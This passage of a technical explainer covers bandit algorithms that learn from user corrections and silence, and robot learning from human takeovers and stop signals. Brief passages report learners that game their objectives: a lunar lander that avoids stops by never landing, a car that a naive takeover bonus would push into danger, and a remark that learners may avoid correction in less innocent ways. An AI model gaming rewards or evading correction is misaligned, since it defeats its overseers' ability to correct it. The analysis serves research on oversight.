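The proof counts each of the T₀ exploratory rounds as a complete loss, so exploration adds regret of order T₀. Afterwards, the estimates have errors of order 1/√T₀, which add up to about T/√T₀ over the remaining rounds. The two amounts are equal when T₀ is $T^{2/3}$, which makes total regret of order $T^{2/3}$. This matches the lower bound, as long as fidelity is measured against the permitted limit or ε is small.

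For a million rounds, T₀ is 10,000 and the exploration phase lasts 40,000 rounds, or 4% of the total. Half of the exploration rounds have random suggestions and half have blank bars.

These figures ignore K and the size of the policy class, |Π|, which can matter a great deal. In the aligned case, where α = 1 and d is at most of order 1/√T, the best μ is about 1/√K. K then disappears from the error in choosing a policy for a given μ. It remains in the error from choosing μ itself, but that choice is only between a few dozen candidates. The reward regret is of order

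$$T\sqrt{\frac{K\log T}{T_0}} + T\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\Pi|)}{T_0}} + T_0$$

Let m be the larger of K log T and log(T|Π|). Setting T₀ to $T^{2/3}m^{1/3}$ balances the sum, and the total is

$$\text{reward regret} = O\Big(T^{2/3}\,\max\{K\log T,\ \log(T|\Pi|)\}^{1/3}\Big)$$

Agarwal and colleagues choose the same T₀, but the bound on their next line takes the minimum of the two quantities when it should take the maximum. That bound can't follow from their argument, because it can be smaller than T₀, which they have already counted as regret.

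In the misaligned case, where d doesn't shrink as T grows, EFBO has to rely on real rewards alone. T₀ and the reward regret are then both of order $T^{2/3}(K\log(T|\Pi|))^{1/3}$. Alignment helps because it avoids multiplying K by log(T|Π|).

To see the size of the difference, take a million rounds, 16 candidate words, and a class of policies that differ in 1,000 yes-or-no settings, so that |Π| is $2^{1000}$. With all constants set to 1, the results are:

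| | T₀ | Exploration phase | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only T | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| Aligned signals | 89,000 | 356,000 | 36% |
| Misaligned signals | 224,000 | 898,000 | 90% |

The minimum in the printed bound would give a regret of about 60,000 in the aligned case, less than the T₀ of 89,000. The table also suggests that EFBO would be impractical for a large policy class unless the signals agreed well or T were much larger, although worst-case bounds are often pessimistic. The developer also has to fix T₀ before learning which case applies, and choosing μ from data doesn't solve this because the exploration is over by then.

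### Why ordinary bandits shouldn't explore first

In an ordinary bandit, the same plan wastes many rounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses a learner that tries each of two actions $N$ times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Over $T$ rounds, the best $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Spreading the random choices over time improves the early rounds but gives the same regret rate. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), a learner has to adapt its exploration to what it observes to do better.

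The textbook's simplest adaptive method alternates between the two actions until the evidence clearly favours one. If their average rewards differ by 0.5, in a million rounds it will almost certainly drop the worse action within about 1,800 tries of it, losing about 900 in reward. A learner that always tries each action 10,000 times loses 5,000. If the actions are nearly equal, the adaptive method explores for longer but loses very little reward on each try. Its regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

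The same is true with contexts and a large policy class. *Taming the Monster* (2014) gives an oracle-based optimisation algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}$, and attributes the $T^{2/3}$ rate of earlier methods to their uniformly random exploration. In the harder setting where an opponent fixes the losses in advance, oracle-based methods took longer to improve on $T^{2/3}$. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, report a method that reaches $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, provided the learner can draw extra sample contexts.

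Showing a blank suggestion bar is different because it loses about the same reward however close the competing policies are. Adaptive exploration therefore can't improve the worst-case rate, and exploring first is good enough. The situation is similar when a learner loses a fixed amount of reward each time it observes one. In *Bandits with costly reward observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for that problem and match it with a non-adaptive method.

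### Limits of EFBO

Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments with EFBO, so the evidence for it is only theoretical. The theory assumes a finite policy class, a known revealing action in every context, and an oracle that always finds the best policy. Training a neural network finds a good policy, but usually with no guarantee that it is the best.

EFBO also needs many oracle calls, because its guarantee requires the simulated game to last on the order of T turns for each μ. With 40 values of μ and a million rounds, that is about 40 million calls, compared with about 150 for the algorithm in *Taming the Monster* with the same K and Π (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). In practice, a developer could probably find a good value of λ with far fewer calls, since it is a single number.

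The users who arrive first bear all the losses from exploration. For 40,000 rounds they see either a random candidate or nothing, and everyone later benefits. The theory assumes that rounds are independent draws from the same mix of contexts, so a company could spread the exploratory rounds over many people, a few each, without affecting the estimates, though this would not reduce the total loss. The same assumption justifies ending learning after the exploration phase, but EFBO's policy will not adapt if people later start writing about new things.

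EFBO also does not use the corrections that users volunteer. When a user rejects a random word and types another, EFBO records a reward of zero and discards the typed word. It also discards all corrections after the exploration phase. This avoids the bias in those corrections, but EFBO must then obtain every label by showing a blank bar, even if users would have corrected most of its bad suggestions anyway.

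## Using silence as evidence to ask less often

If users reliably correct bad suggestions, their silence shows that a suggestion was reasonably good, and the learner can show fewer blank bars than EFBO does. Agarwal and colleagues turn this into an assumption about how large an error a silent user can be hiding:

$$\text{if the user stays silent after } a_t, \text{ then}\quad \Delta(a_t, \bar a(x_t); x_t) < \nu$$

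If the silence margin ν is 0.05, a user who doesn't correct "soon" must have wanted a word less than 0.05 away from it, perhaps "shortly" but not "tonight". Users may also correct smaller errors, but they have to correct every error of size ν or more. The assumption therefore excludes people who overlook a serious error or trust the system too much.

The two users in the proof of the $T^{2/3}$ limit violate the assumption for any useful ν, because they stay silent even when the fast policy's choice is completely wrong. An algorithm that relies on the assumption can therefore do better than $T^{2/3}$.

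Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the surrogate loss behaves like a distance, meaning that it is the same in both directions and that going via a third word is never shorter than going directly. One silent round then gives information about every candidate. If "later" is 0.30 from "soon" and the user accepted "soon", then "later" is between 0.25 and 0.35 from whatever the user wanted.

### A learner that keeps discarding policies

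Unlike EFBO, Agarwal and colleagues' other algorithm learns throughout, and it has three parts.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies that might still satisfy the fidelity constraint. After each round, it updates its estimate of every policy's surrogate loss and permanently removes the policies that look too far from what users want.

To choose among the remaining policies, it uses an established bandit algorithm called Exp4, which picks each policy with probability proportional to its weight. A policy's weight falls exponentially as its total estimated loss grows. As in EFBO, this loss combines real rewards, multiplied by μ, with the estimated surrogate loss, multiplied by 1 − μ.

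The best μ is unknown, so the algorithm runs about 40 copies of Exp4 (for a million rounds), each with a different μ. A master algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each round and gradually favours the copies that receive more reward. This method, called corralling, replaces the fresh batch of data that EFBO uses to choose μ.

Unlike EFBO, Exp4 has to store a weight for every policy, which is impossible for a class of $2^{1000}$ policies. Agarwal and colleagues leave a computationally efficient version to future work.

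They propose three ways to estimate the surrogate loss, which differ in when the learner shows a blank bar.

### Treating an uncorrected suggestion as the user's choice

The simplest estimate assumes that a silent user wanted exactly what the learner suggested:

$$\hat\Delta_t(\pi) = \begin{cases} \Delta(\pi(x_t), a_t; x_t) & \text{if the user stays silent} \\ \Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t) & \text{if the user corrects} \end{cases}$$

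This requires no blank bars, so it works even in applications that have no revealing action. Each estimate is wrong by less than ν.

However, the errors favour whatever the learner already suggests. Suppose a user wanted "shortly", which is 0.04 from "soon", but silently accepted "soon". The learner estimates a loss of 0 for "soon" and 0.04 for "shortly", when the true losses are the reverse. Its estimate of the difference between the two losses is therefore off by 0.08, twice the distance between the words.

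The rule for discarding policies therefore has to allow for errors of 2ν. After t rounds, the learner keeps a policy only if

$$\text{its average } \hat\Delta \;\le\; \text{lowest average } \hat\Delta + \epsilon + 2\nu + 4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(T|\Pi|/\delta)}{t}}$$

where δ is the acceptable probability that the rule goes wrong. The square root allows for chance variation and shrinks as data accumulate, but 2ν does not shrink. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

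$$\text{fidelity regret} \;\le\; T(\epsilon + 4\nu) + 8\sqrt{2T\log(T|\Pi|)}$$

The bound contains 4ν because a surviving policy can look 2ν worse than the best one, and that comparison can be wrong by another 2ν.

Apart from the tolerance term, fidelity regret is of order √T only if ν is of order 1/√T or less. For a million rounds, ν would need to be about 0.001 or less, so users would have to correct almost every suggestion that differed from the word they had in mind.

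The three keyboard policies from the first example show what goes wrong with a larger margin. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a silence margin of 0.05, the rule keeps any policy that appears to be within 0.15 of the best. Policy A's surrogate loss is 0.15 above the lowest, so the rule would keep A even with perfectly accurate estimates, although the constraint was supposed to exclude it. Exp4 would then favour A because it earns the most. Choosing A instead of policy B would add 130,000 to the fidelity regret over a million rounds.

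Reward regret is less of a problem. Treating silence as agreement makes the surrogate loss a less reliable guide to reward, but the learner can, if necessary, put all its weight on real rewards, which keeps reward regret at order √T.

The designer also has to know ν in advance. Setting it too high keeps bad policies, while setting it too low can permanently remove the best permitted policy.

### Correcting the bias with a few blank bars

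A learner can remove this bias by showing a blank bar in a small random share γ of rounds. It compares the typed word with its estimate for that round, and scales up the difference to represent the rounds in which it didn't check:

$$\bar\Delta_t(\pi) = \hat\Delta_t(\pi) + \frac{Z_t}{\gamma}\Big(\Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t) - \hat\Delta_t(\pi)\Big)$$

Here $Z_t$ is 1 if the learner deliberately showed a blank bar and 0 otherwise. The estimator is doubly robust. As long as γ is known, a poor baseline (the starting estimate) doesn't bias the result, though a good one makes it less noisy.

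For example, suppose the baseline is 0.30, the true loss is 0.33, and the learner shows a blank bar in one round out of 1,000. The combined estimate is 0.30 in most rounds and 0.30 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.3 in blank-bar rounds, so it averages 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 per round. If the learner ignored the baseline and weighted each blank-bar observation by 1,000, the standard deviation would be 10.4, and the learner would need about 120 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

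As printed, though, the correction is always zero. When the learner shows a blank bar, the user reveals the wanted word, and the definition of $\hat\Delta_t$ then sets the baseline equal to the true loss, so there is no difference to scale up. In all other rounds, $Z_t$ is zero. The appendix's proof that the estimator is unbiased assumes that the baseline doesn't depend on whether the learner showed a blank bar, but the printed baseline does.

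The learner can't fix this by using the estimate it would have had after showing its ordinary suggestion, because when it shows a blank bar, it can't tell whether the user would have corrected that suggestion. It could instead always compare policies with its own intended suggestion, but this baseline can be wrong by as much as 1 when the suggestion is bad, so a small ν would no longer keep the noise low.

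A baseline that meets the proof's requirement can be built from the silence margin itself. The learner picks its ordinary suggestion $a_t$ first and then decides at random whether to replace it with a blank bar. In both cases it uses

$$B_t(\pi) = \begin{cases} \Delta(\pi(x_t), \bar a(x_t); x_t) & \text{if } \Delta(a_t, \bar a(x_t); x_t) \ge \nu \\ \Delta(\pi(x_t), a_t; x_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

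The learner can always calculate this baseline, because it has the wanted word after a blank bar or a correction, and the second line applies after silence. The baseline depends only on the context, the intended suggestion and the wanted word, and it is never wrong by more than ν. The only drawback is that the baseline ignores corrections smaller than ν. Agarwal and colleagues don't give this construction, but it has the properties their proof uses.

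With a valid baseline, the variance of each estimate is at most 2 + 2ν²/γ. Agarwal and colleagues set γ to $\nu/T^{1/4}$, which means about $\nu T^{3/4}$ blank bars in total. Ignoring constants and a smaller term, the learner now keeps a policy if its average estimate is within

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\max(1, \nu T^{1/4})\,\log(T|\Pi|/\delta)}{t}}$$

of the lowest. The 2ν has gone, so everything except the tolerance shrinks with more data, and the learner eventually discards policy A.

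Apart from the tolerance term, both regrets are now of order √T as long as ν is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$. For a million rounds, the largest suitable margin rises from about 0.001 to about 0.032. The learner would show around 1,000 blank bars at that margin, compared with EFBO's 20,000 blank bars and 20,000 random suggestions (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors).

The argument has one other gap. Exp4 doesn't update its weights after blank-bar rounds, which are the only rounds with a correction. The correction therefore improves the discarding rule but not the blended losses that Exp4 uses, so the reward guarantee should still include an allowance for ν. The allowance doesn't change the √T rate, because the learner can again rely on real rewards alone.

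### How large the margin can be

As the margin ν grows, the learner shows more blank bars and eventually loses more reward than EFBO. Agarwal and colleagues put this point at $\nu = T^{-7/24}$, or about 0.018 for a million rounds. But that is smaller than $T^{-1/4}$, so it falls inside the range where they guarantee √T regret. At that margin, the learner would show only about 560 blank bars.

Setting the number of blank bars, $\nu T^{3/4}$, equal to $T^{2/3}$ gives the correct threshold, $\nu = T^{-1/12}$, or about 0.32 for a million rounds. The method is therefore useful for much larger margins than the paper suggests. Agarwal and colleagues propose that, above the threshold, the learner stop showing blank bars after about $T^{2/3}$ of them, which would keep both regrets at order $T^{2/3}$.

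A different choice of γ would make the cap unnecessary. The learner shows γT blank bars, and the noise in its estimates adds about $\nu\sqrt{T/\gamma}$ to fidelity regret. Setting γ to $\nu^{2/3}T^{-1/3}$ makes these two quantities equal, at $(\nu T)^{2/3}$ each. This value is √T when ν is $T^{-1/4}$ and rises to $T^{2/3}$ when ν is 1, which means the learner gets no information from silence.

The table compares the options for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the tolerance term.

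| ν | Fidelity regret with no blank bars | Blank bars at the paper's rate | Fidelity regret at the paper's rate | Blank bars, and also fidelity regret, at the balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| 0.32 | 320,000 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 5,600 | 10,000 |

### Following up on silent rounds

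The baseline is a problem because a blank bar replaces the suggestion, so the learner never sees how the user would have reacted to it. The system can avoid this by showing its suggestion as usual, waiting for the reaction, and then, in a random share of rounds, asking a follow-up question about what the user had wanted. The learner then has its baseline before it decides whether to ask, so the doubly robust formula works as printed.

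Recall policy A, which made errors in 20% of rounds while users corrected it in only 14%. Suppose the company collects 10,000 rounds and asks a follow-up question in 100 of them, chosen at random. It estimates the total error rate by adding two numbers:

1. The share of all rounds with a correction, which is about 14%. With 10,000 rounds, its standard error is only 0.35 percentage points.
2. The share of the 100 follow-ups that uncover an error the user had not corrected, which is 6% on average. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94 / 100}$, or about 2.4 points.

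The sum averages 20%, the true error rate, and its standard error is also about 2.4 points. If the company used only the 100 answers and ignored how users had reacted, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/100}$, or 4.0 points. It would then need about 280 questions to bring the standard error down to 2.4 points.

The company can do slightly better by asking only after silence, since a correction already reveals the wanted word. About 7% of silent rounds contain an error. Asking 100 questions in silent rounds reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points.

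This is still not enough to compare policy A with policy B, whose true error rate was 16%. With 100 random follow-ups for each policy, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a true difference of 4 points could easily be missed. With 400 each, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the difference would usually be clear.

The example also shows that the silence margin is a demanding assumption. If every error counts as a loss of 1, users who overlook even a few errors satisfy it only for ν above 1, where it is useless. Yet under policy A, the average loss hidden by silence is only 0.06 per round. By the same distance argument as before, the bias in any policy's average $\hat\Delta$ can't exceed that average hidden loss.

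So a company could measure the average hidden loss with follow-up questions instead of guessing the worst case. It would have to keep measuring, because the hidden loss depends on which suggestions users see (it is 0.02 under policy B). Agarwal and colleagues don't analyse this approach, but they name learning without a known ν as an important problem for future work.

Follow-up answers can also be wrong, because someone who overlooked an error the first time may overlook it again or simply confirm the word they accepted. In that case the 6% would be an underestimate.

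### Asking only when the remaining policies disagree

The learner can also show fewer blank bars by comparing what its remaining policies would suggest. If every one would suggest either "soon" or "shortly", finding out what the user wanted would hardly help to choose between the policies, because their surrogate losses can't differ by more than the distance between the two words. The user's answer matters more if one policy would suggest "soon" and another "tonight".

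Agarwal and colleagues' third method uses this idea, which comes from active learning, the study of learners that choose which labels to request. The learner shows a blank bar if two remaining policies have suggestions at least $\epsilon + r_t/2$ apart, where

$$r_t = 4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{t}}$$

It adds up each policy's surrogate loss over only the blank-bar rounds and discards any policy whose total is more than $(2\epsilon + 3r_t)t$ above the lowest. In the other rounds, Exp4 uses the best-scoring remaining policy's suggestion as a stand-in for what the user wanted.

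This method doesn't need a silence margin, because it never interprets silence. It also makes no use of the corrections that users volunteer.

The method needs a low-noise condition on the policies. In the version used in the proof, every policy must either have an average surrogate loss at least 3ε + τ above the lowest, or stay within (2ε + τ)/4 of the best policy's suggestion in every context. The number τ measures how clearly the bad policies stand out. After enough recommendations go uncorrected, the learner has discarded all the clearly worse policies. The remaining policies make nearly the same suggestions, so the learner stops asking.

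The number of blank bars is then of order log(T|Π|)/τ². With a million rounds and 1,000 policies, this is about 80 for τ = 0.5, 2,100 for τ = 0.1, and 52,000 for τ = 0.02. The bound in the appendix also multiplies these numbers by 80, so with a modest τ it could allow more blank bars than EFBO would show.

The main text of the paper gives a simpler condition, that every word other than the best policy's suggestion is at least ε + τ away from it. Agarwal and colleagues state that this implies the condition in the appendix, but it doesn't. Suppose a typist ends messages with "thanks" and "cheers" equally often, and there are two policies, one that always suggests "thanks" and one that always suggests "cheers". If the words are far apart, the simpler condition holds. But the policies have the same average loss, so the learner is unlikely ever to discard either. Because they disagree every time,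 the learner would keep showing blank bars indefinitely. Capping the number of blank bars, which Agarwal and colleagues also suggest, would bring the regret back to order $T^{2/3}$.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is looser than before, because it allows a surrogate loss of up to 3ε above the lowest. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the loss could be up to 0.15 above the lowest, which would again permit policy A.

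The condition also excludes a very common situation. A policy might match the best one except in rare messages with medical terms, where its suggestions are far off. Its average loss would be barely higher, but some of its suggestions would be very different, so it would meet neither requirement. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) uses a more flexible approach. Its learner asks an expert when the estimated gap between the best option and the runner-up is small compared with its uncertainty. One of the paper's bounds on the number of questions depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how quickly disagreement becomes rare as the learner narrows down the candidates. By that measure, a policy that is unusual only in rare messages should cause few questions. But the learner gets labels only by asking for them, so the paper doesn't address how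 to interpret silence.

### Whether real users have a silence margin

Agarwal and colleagues did not test their assumption about silence on real users, and they call for studies of user behaviour to test it. Anthropic's paid testers had no useful silence margin. The most relevant models of when people step in come from robotics, where a person watches a robot and can take over.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, replace the sharp margin with a gradual one. In their model, the probability that a person intervenes is

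$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(g - c)$$

where g is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1, a person intervenes 50% of the time when g is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 3. Silence after a bad action becomes unlikely as the action gets worse, but it is never impossible, so no fixed ν holds in every round.

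The model also differs in that the person must decide whether to stay silent before seeing the robot's action. Their silence therefore shows that they expected the robot to do well, though they may have been wrong.

Korkmaz and Bıyık train the robot's policy on both interventions and silence. In their study, ten participants took over about 30–40% of the time while a robot arm tried to put a block through a hole. Their model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier data, and better than always guessing that nobody would intervene. This is some evidence that a threshold on quality describes how real people intervene. Their simulations are weaker evidence because the simulated people followed the same model that the learner assumed. Korkmaz and Bıyık also set c by hand for each task, with values from 3 to 150 because the scale of g varies between tasks.

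*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people took over from a robot after periods in which it had stopped making progress or was losing ground, rather than in response to single actions. The study recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, and compared the value of each action the robot chose with the value of the best available action. If people had a margin for each action, the robot's actions should have been noticeably worse when they took over, but the comparison looked nearly the same whether or not they did.

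Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model a person who intervenes with one probability if progress over the last k steps is below a threshold, and with another probability otherwise. They fitted k and the threshold to real takeover data, then used the model to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking exactly matched the one from tests with real people, while a model based on the quality of single actions matched it less well. The tests involved only four participants and two tasks, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it may seem.

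If people judge a robot's progress over several steps, their silence after a particular action is weak evidence about that action, because they may be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. Assuming a silence margin for each round is more plausible for a keyboard, where each word is a separate choice and the typist gains nothing by waiting.

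## Learning from human takeovers in robots and vehicles

A robot's actions affect the situations it faces next, whereas a poor word suggestion has no effect on the next message. A car that drifts to the right is closer to the kerb a second later, and a policy trained only on well-centred driving may not have learned to steer it back.

Errors therefore accumulate quickly. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step, then stays lost for the rest of the run. A 10-step run contains about 0.05 bad steps on average and a 100-step run about 5, which is about 100 times as many in a run ten times as long. If the policy could recover within one step, the averages would be about 0.01 and 0.1.

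The well-known DAgger algorithm teaches a learner to recover from its mistakes by letting it act and asking an expert for the right action in each state it reaches. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this works badly when the expert is a person. A driver whose steering affects the car only intermittently, or not at all, gets misleading feedback and may start to overcorrect.

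Takeovers avoid this problem because the human has full control while correcting. The human watches the learner, takes over when something goes wrong and hands control back once the danger has passed. The learner gets a demonstration of how to recover and evidence that something shortly before the takeover was bad. It also gets weak evidence that the human approved of everything they watched without reacting.

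### What four methods learn from one drive

Suppose a car makes one decision per second and a parked van blocks its lane. The car drives well for six seconds. It should start to change lanes at second 7, but it continues straight at seconds 7 and 8. At second 9 the supervisor takes the wheel, brakes hard and steers around the van, then returns control to the car at second 12.

| Method | Seconds 1–6 | Second 7 (the mistake) | Second 8 | Seconds 9–11 (human driving) |
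|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Not used | Actions to copy |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough | Good enough | Not good enough | Better than the alternatives |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 |
| Stop signal only | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped | No data, because the run has ended |

None of these labels marks second 7 as the mistake. The supervisor took two seconds to react, so the learner has to infer which action caused the trouble.

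### Copying the human's recovery

HG-DAgger (the HG stands for "human-gated") starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. During each batch of drives it records what the learner observed and what the human did, but only while the human is in control. It adds these pairs to the training set D and retrains the policy to imitate them, for example by minimising

$$-\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi(a \mid o)$$

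where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy chooses the human's action a after observation o.

In the example, the car learns to brake and swerve when a van is close, but it gets no signal that it should have changed lanes earlier. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, note that such a system may learn to correct its mistakes rather than avoid them.

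*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a related method that uses the timing of takeovers to weight its training examples. The paper observes that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a difficult part of a task, and hand back control once the robot is through it, so takeovers show where the difficult parts are.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and received at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the final test, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times.

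However, the test was short. Judging from the rates, the two other policies each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averaged one collision per kilometre would have a 37% chance of driving a kilometre without one, so the difference from DAgger could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions.

### Constraints from both takeovers and silence

Expert Intervention Learning also uses the time when the human doesn't take over. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats both takeovers and periods without them as information about the quality of a state, an action, or both. It turns this information into constraints on the learner's value function, Q(s, a), which estimates how well things will go after action a in state s.

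One can write the idea, in a simple form, with a threshold b for "good enough":

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &\ge b && \text{if the human let the action pass} \\ Q(s,a) &< b && \text{if the action led to a takeover} \\ Q(s,a_h) &\ge Q(s,a') \text{ for every } a' && \text{if the human chose } a_h \end{aligned}$$

The loss is the total amount by which the current estimates violate these constraints. If b is 0.5 and the learner rates continuing straight at second 8 as 0.7, the violation is 0.2, and the update lowers that estimate. The learner then picks the action with the highest value.

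The car can now learn that it was already in trouble before the human took over. But if the human takes two seconds to react, the mistake at second 7 still counts as acceptable under the first constraint, because the human has not yet taken over. A designer could leave the last few seconds before each takeover unlabelled, but this would lose the data closest to the mistake.

Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a real and a simulated driving task with a human expert. The method learned to avoid collisions from scratch using a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving.

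### Penalising what led to the takeover

Both methods assume that the human's actions are worth copying. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but the car should learn to avoid such situations rather than to brake at the last moment.

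RLIF therefore learns from the decision to take over. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and applies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is what the policy would do there, and γ, which is 0.99 here, slightly discounts the future.

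This rule passes the penalty back to earlier actions. If the car always continues straight, the −1 at second 8 gives second 7 a value of −0.99 and second 1 a value of −0.93, so discounting alone hardly separates the mistake from the good driving before it. If the car changes lanes at second 7 in another run and nobody takes over, that action has a value of 0. Once the policy prefers changing lanes, the values of seconds 1–6 rise towards 0, while continuing straight at second 7 stays near −0.99. RLIF can therefore find the mistake without a label marking it, but only by trying alternatives.

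In simulation, RLIF did very well with unskilled overseers. In one test with a walking robot, scores were scaled so that a reference expert scores 100. When the overseer scored about 20, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12.

However, RLIF needs an overseer who recognises mistakes, even if that person isn't a skilled operator. The simulated overseer decided when to take over by using a separate and much better judge of the robot's actions. When Luo and colleagues replaced this judge with a value function trained on data from an expert with a skill of about 10, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 34. With takeovers at random times, it scored 19.

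*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A teacher who takes over whenever the learner acts differently has to be nearly optimal, because the learner never gets to explore other actions. If the teacher instead takes over only when the expected long-term outcome gets worse, the learner can surpass the teacher.

### Inferring what is forbidden from stop signals

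The simplest form of supervision is a stop button. The supervisor ends the run without showing what the robot should have done, so the robot has nothing to imitate.

A stop still gives some information about the supervisor's goals. Suppose that the value of a run is w · Φ, where Φ lists totals such as metres travelled and seconds spent too close to another car, and w gives their unknown weights. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats a stop at time t as the constraint

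$$w\cdot\Phi(\text{run up to } t) \;\ge\; w\cdot\Phi(\text{whole run})$$

If the rest of the run would have added 20 metres of progress and two seconds spent too close to the van, the stop implies that those two seconds matter at least as much as the 20 metres. But the constraint only compares a run with a shorter version of itself. The paper proves that comparisons between different runs narrow down the weights further. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise classes emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, because they aren't enough on their own to learn a reward model.

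Another approach is to learn which situations to avoid, without estimating the supervisor's goals. Luo and colleagues describe a navigation system by Kahn and colleagues (2020) that predicts where a user will stop the robot and avoids those states.

Pronovost and colleagues work out what a system can and can't learn by avoiding stops. They assume that some policy never triggers a stop. An action is then forbidden if the supervisor would stop it, or if it may lead to a state from which a stop is unavoidable. This second condition solves the problem of second 7 in principle. If the car can no longer avoid the van after second 7, continuing straight at that point is forbidden, even though the supervisor presses the button later.

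Many policies may remain once the forbidden actions are gone. If the supervisor stops every action that isn't the best one, only the best policy is left. If the supervisor stops only one disastrous action, almost any policy will do. In one simulated test, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. (A learner may also find less innocent ways to avoid correction.)

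Their own method, RIFT, chooses among the permitted policies by staying close to an earlier policy, π₀, which might come from imitation. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)$$

where φ is the probability of a stop, D measures how far the new policy's choices are from the old policy's, and ω is a small weight. The stops rule out bad behaviour and π₀ supplies the purpose of the task, so the lander learned to land.

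RIFT depends on its prior policy, π₀, containing information that the stops don't. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this by testing a prior policy trained only to avoid stops. That policy succeeded in nearly half of its runs, but RIFT hardly improved it.

### Results with people and real robots

RLIF's first tests on a real robot used short tasks, with runs of at most five seconds. The robot arm started from five imperfect demonstrations, and a person supervised it with a 3D mouse. It learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. This is strong evidence that the method worked, although it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. The arm also learned to unfold a cloth, and succeeded in 95% of trials after seven rounds of training.

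Longer tasks have been harder. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared learning methods under real supervisors in 48 training runs on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time, as did HIL, a reinforcement learning method that adds takeovers to its training data and also uses a task reward. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on copying. One of these tasks took about 400 steps, compared with at most 50 in Luo and colleagues' robot tests, so many more actions could have led to each takeover.

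Real takeovers were also poor demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined about 40,000 steps in which people had taken control, and found these actions were worse than demonstrations of the same kind given from the start of a task. People also sometimes solved the task differently from the policy the robot eventually learned, for instance by grasping an object from the other side. Imitating both solutions at once can interfere with learning.

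The Q-OIL method treats human actions as suggestions worth exploring. It adds a small bonus to each step in which the human is in control, on top of a reward for completing the task. With a simple version of this bonus, the car in the driving example would learn to get into trouble, because continuing straight towards the van leads to a takeover, which earns the bonus.

Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value functions. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus b for the current step but uses the first to value everything afterwards:

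$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) \leftarrow r_{\text{task}} + b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{human in control}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',\pi(s'))$$

The policy follows the version with the bonus and also slightly imitates the human's actions. Since the first value function contains no bonuses, none can be credited to the steps that caused the takeover. In simulation, performance stayed stable when the bonus varied by a factor of 50, but with only one value function, it fell as the bonus grew.

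On a real robot arm, Q-OIL learned to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than the baselines', with almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training, and each evaluation had only 10–20 trials. With 20 trials and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so the smallest gains may be due to chance.

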